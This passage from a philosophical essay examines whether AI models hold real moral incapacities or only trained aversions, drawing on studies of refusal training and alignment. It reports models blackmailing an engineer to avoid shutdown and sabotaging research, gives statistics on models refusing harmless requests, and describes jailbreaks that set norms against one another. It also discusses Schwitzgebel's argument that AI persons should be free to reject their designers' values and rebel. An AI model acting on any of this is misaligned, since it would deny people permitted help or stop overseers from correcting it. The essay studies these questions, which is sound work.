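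Another result fits a trained aversion better. Ri and colleagues also tested STAR-1, the method behind the "weed" refusal. On Qwen3-8B, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 45.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, while refusals of harmless ones fell from 44.9% to 14.8%. The training seems to have made Qwen3-8B more likely to refuse and GPT-OSS-20B less likely, without making either much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. All four models in the main tests were of moderate size, and larger ones may behave differently.

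### Rules that don't deserve obedience

A system that responds to reasons should treat a just rule differently from an unjust one. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether AI models do this, using 1,290 invented requests for help getting around rules. In most of the requests, the rule had no good claim to obedience, for instance because it was deeply unfair or came from a body with no authority to impose it. They sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

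The models gave usable help in 24.6% of these cases and refused or deflected in the rest. They helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade good rules, so they distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules. In more than half of their refusals to help evade bad rules, they discussed what was wrong with the rule. A system like this would probably have refused to help Huck hide Jim, perhaps while acknowledging that slavery was wrong.

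Many of the requests asked for information that could itself be dangerous, which might justify a refusal. When Pattison and colleagues excluded those requests, the models still failed to help 59.6% of the time. The figure for how often the models discussed the rule is less reliable, because another AI model classified the answers and found such discussion more often than human reviewers did.

Refusing after recognising a good reason might be a habit, but a system with an exclusionary rule would also refuse. One reason for such a rule is that the husband could say the refuge is holding his wife illegally, and the assistant couldn't check. OpenAI gives a different reason to be cautious about letting models judge for themselves. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very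 large scale.

Simply making a model more helpful doesn't solve the problem. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of requests to evade bad rules, the highest rate in the study, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade good ones.

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière argues that current training gives models only shallow dispositions. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and attackers get around the training by setting these norms against each other. For example, the husband might say that his wife will die without her medicine, so that keeping her address secret seems harmful. Millière thinks people resist such tricks better because they can deliberate about which norm matters in the situation. That is true of people who deliberate well, but someone who considers every argument will also fall for some bad ones, as the woman with 1,000 arguments for betrayal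 did. An assistant that could not tell the husband her address might therefore protect the wife better than one that thought hard about each new story.

### Training on refusals and training on reasons

The most direct comparison between habits and reasons is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company that makes Claude. The researchers used fictional scenarios in which an AI can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Across three scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22% of the time.

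They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down a very similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new examples, using extra instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. In the new examples, the AI also explained why it turned down the temptation, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

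In a third set of examples, the AI faced no temptation itself but gave thoughtful advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas. Training on these examples worked as well as the best of the earlier training, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to handle the original scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

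The experiment doesn't isolate reasons completely. To make the advice examples, the researchers had a model rewrite each answer to fit the company's written principles, and without that step the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in many ways besides giving better reasons. The "reasons" were also explanations written for users, so they may not match the process that produced the behaviour.

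Kutasov and colleagues include a sample of the model's reasoning after the advice training. The model lists blackmail as the first of five options, objects that it would be manipulative and unethical, and decides to accept being shut down. McDowell's virtuous person would see no reason for the blackmail, and Anscombe's just person would not have listed it as an option. The sample is closer to Luther's speech, though we can't tell from one refusal whether the model could have chosen otherwise. Part of the model's argument is about being "the kind of AI system that deserves trust". Williams might have called this moral self-indulgence, since the engineer's privacy was reason enough to refuse.

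There is also some evidence that the model's good behaviour depended on the character it was playing. In a test before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. We would doubt a woman's loyalty if she became more likely to betray her friend when someone called her by a different name.

Good results in tests may not carry over to real work. Anthropic examined cybersecurity incidents and found that Claude Mythos 5 had shown biased reasoning in one of them. The company's pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe. Anthropic could not find a single cause. Biased reasoning has become less common across its models, which it suspects is due to changes in training.

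### A character that somebody else chose

If later training succeeds and the assistant reliably responds to the danger to the residents, a critic may say that this concern still belongs to the developers, who put it there. Frankfurt would disagree, because he thinks the origin of a trait doesn't matter. Williams might ask, as he did about upbringing, who existed beforehand to be brainwashed.

With a language model, something does exist before the training. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned earlier from text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. But a base model can continue a story in the voice of almost any character. That makes it more like a library than a child with a will of her own, so it is hard to see whom the training would have wronged.

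A different finding is more relevant on Frankfurt's view. When the researchers asked models what Claude thinks and what "you" think, the answers differed, even with Claude Opus 4.5. They take this to mean that the model does not fully attach to the Claude character. If models can identify with anything, such a difference is better evidence that the character is not the model's own than the fact that somebody designed it.

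But developers could probably close the gap with more training, and then they would have installed the endorsement as well as the concern. Frankfurt's account allows this. Someone who thinks the history matters could ask instead whether the model had a chance, during training, to encounter considerations against what it was learning. Twain had no such chance as a child, when his conscience was formed. The advice examples are better in this respect, since they deal with hard cases, but the company also rewrote the answers to agree with its own principles.

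### Klara in the junkyard

Installing a moral incapacity in a machine may be wrong even if the incapacity can be the machine's own. Schwitzgebel (2025) begins *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* with Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an "Artificial Friend" designed to be devoted to a girl called Josie. She would gladly die to make Josie's life slightly better, and she ends up in a junkyard, looking back contentedly on her years of service.

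By Frankfurt's standard, Klara's will is about as free as a will can be, because she wholeheartedly accepts her devotion. Schwitzgebel nevertheless thinks building her would be an atrocity. She matters as much as Josie does, but her makers have left her unable to see it, so she lacks self-respect. He argues that safe and aligned systems, which never act against human interests and share human goals, can't reject their designers' values or rebel against oppression. Any AI with the moral standing of a human being should be able to do both, so no such AI should be safe and aligned.

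He would allow exceptions, for example if humanity could survive only by building such a system. The argument also doesn't apply to AI systems that lack human-like moral standing. But he doubts that anyone will know how to identify that standing within the next twenty years, and recommends that developers not make a system safe and aligned unless they know that the system lacks such standing.

This is a strong argument against designing Klara, who can't put herself first in anything that matters to Josie. But an assistant at the refuge that could not betray a resident might still complain about its work, refuse other orders, or leave. Schwitzgebel describes a university custodian who likes his modest job and spends his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. He would still have self-respect if there were some things he could never do to the students.

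A broader incapacity, such as being unable to kill anyone, is harder to reconcile with Schwitzgebel's view that AI persons should be able to revolt violently if people treat them badly enough. Yet a human pacifist who could not kill her captors need not think she matters less than they do. Schwitzgebel could reply that she had a childhood in which she might have rejected pacifism, and in earlier work he and Mara Garza argued that AI persons should have a comparable period to explore their values. If he is right, developers could hope that an AI person would grow into someone who couldn't kill, but they could not guarantee it.

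### When the rules themselves are dangerous

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a powerful AI system could be dangerous even if it followed a standard version of deontology. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results. Many of these theories include strong rules against harming people, which is why developers might expect them to make an AI safe.

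Baum is more optimistic and thinks ethical systems will be safe in practice, because their developers will design them to behave well wherever the developers intend to use them. D'Alessandro is concerned with systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. We could not reverse such a catastrophe, and we could never be nearly certain that we had chosen the right moral rules, that training had instilled them, or that the system was applying them correctly. So he thinks safety should come before morality when the risk of catastrophe is great enough.

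He also borrows an example from Williams, who imagined wise and fair-minded aliens concluding that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought we would be right to resist them, out of something like loyalty to humanity. On this view, we would not be obliged to let an AI remove us just because its moral reasoning was excellent.

A moral incapacity might help here, as Frankfurt thought it might help a utilitarian. An AI that calculated that humanity should end might be unable to act on that conclusion. For this to work, the incapacity could not depend on the AI's moral theory, since an error in the theory would then corrupt both the conclusion and the incapacity. The developers would also have to know that they had produced an incapacity and not just an aversion that a new situation could remove.

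Even a genuine incapacity would cover only what the assistant does knowingly. Suppose the husband pretends to be a florist with a delivery for his wife, and the assistant sends him the address so that she can have her flowers. This is compatible with an incapacity to knowingly give him the address, because the assistant did not know who he was. The program that deletes addresses would have stopped the message, even though it has no character.
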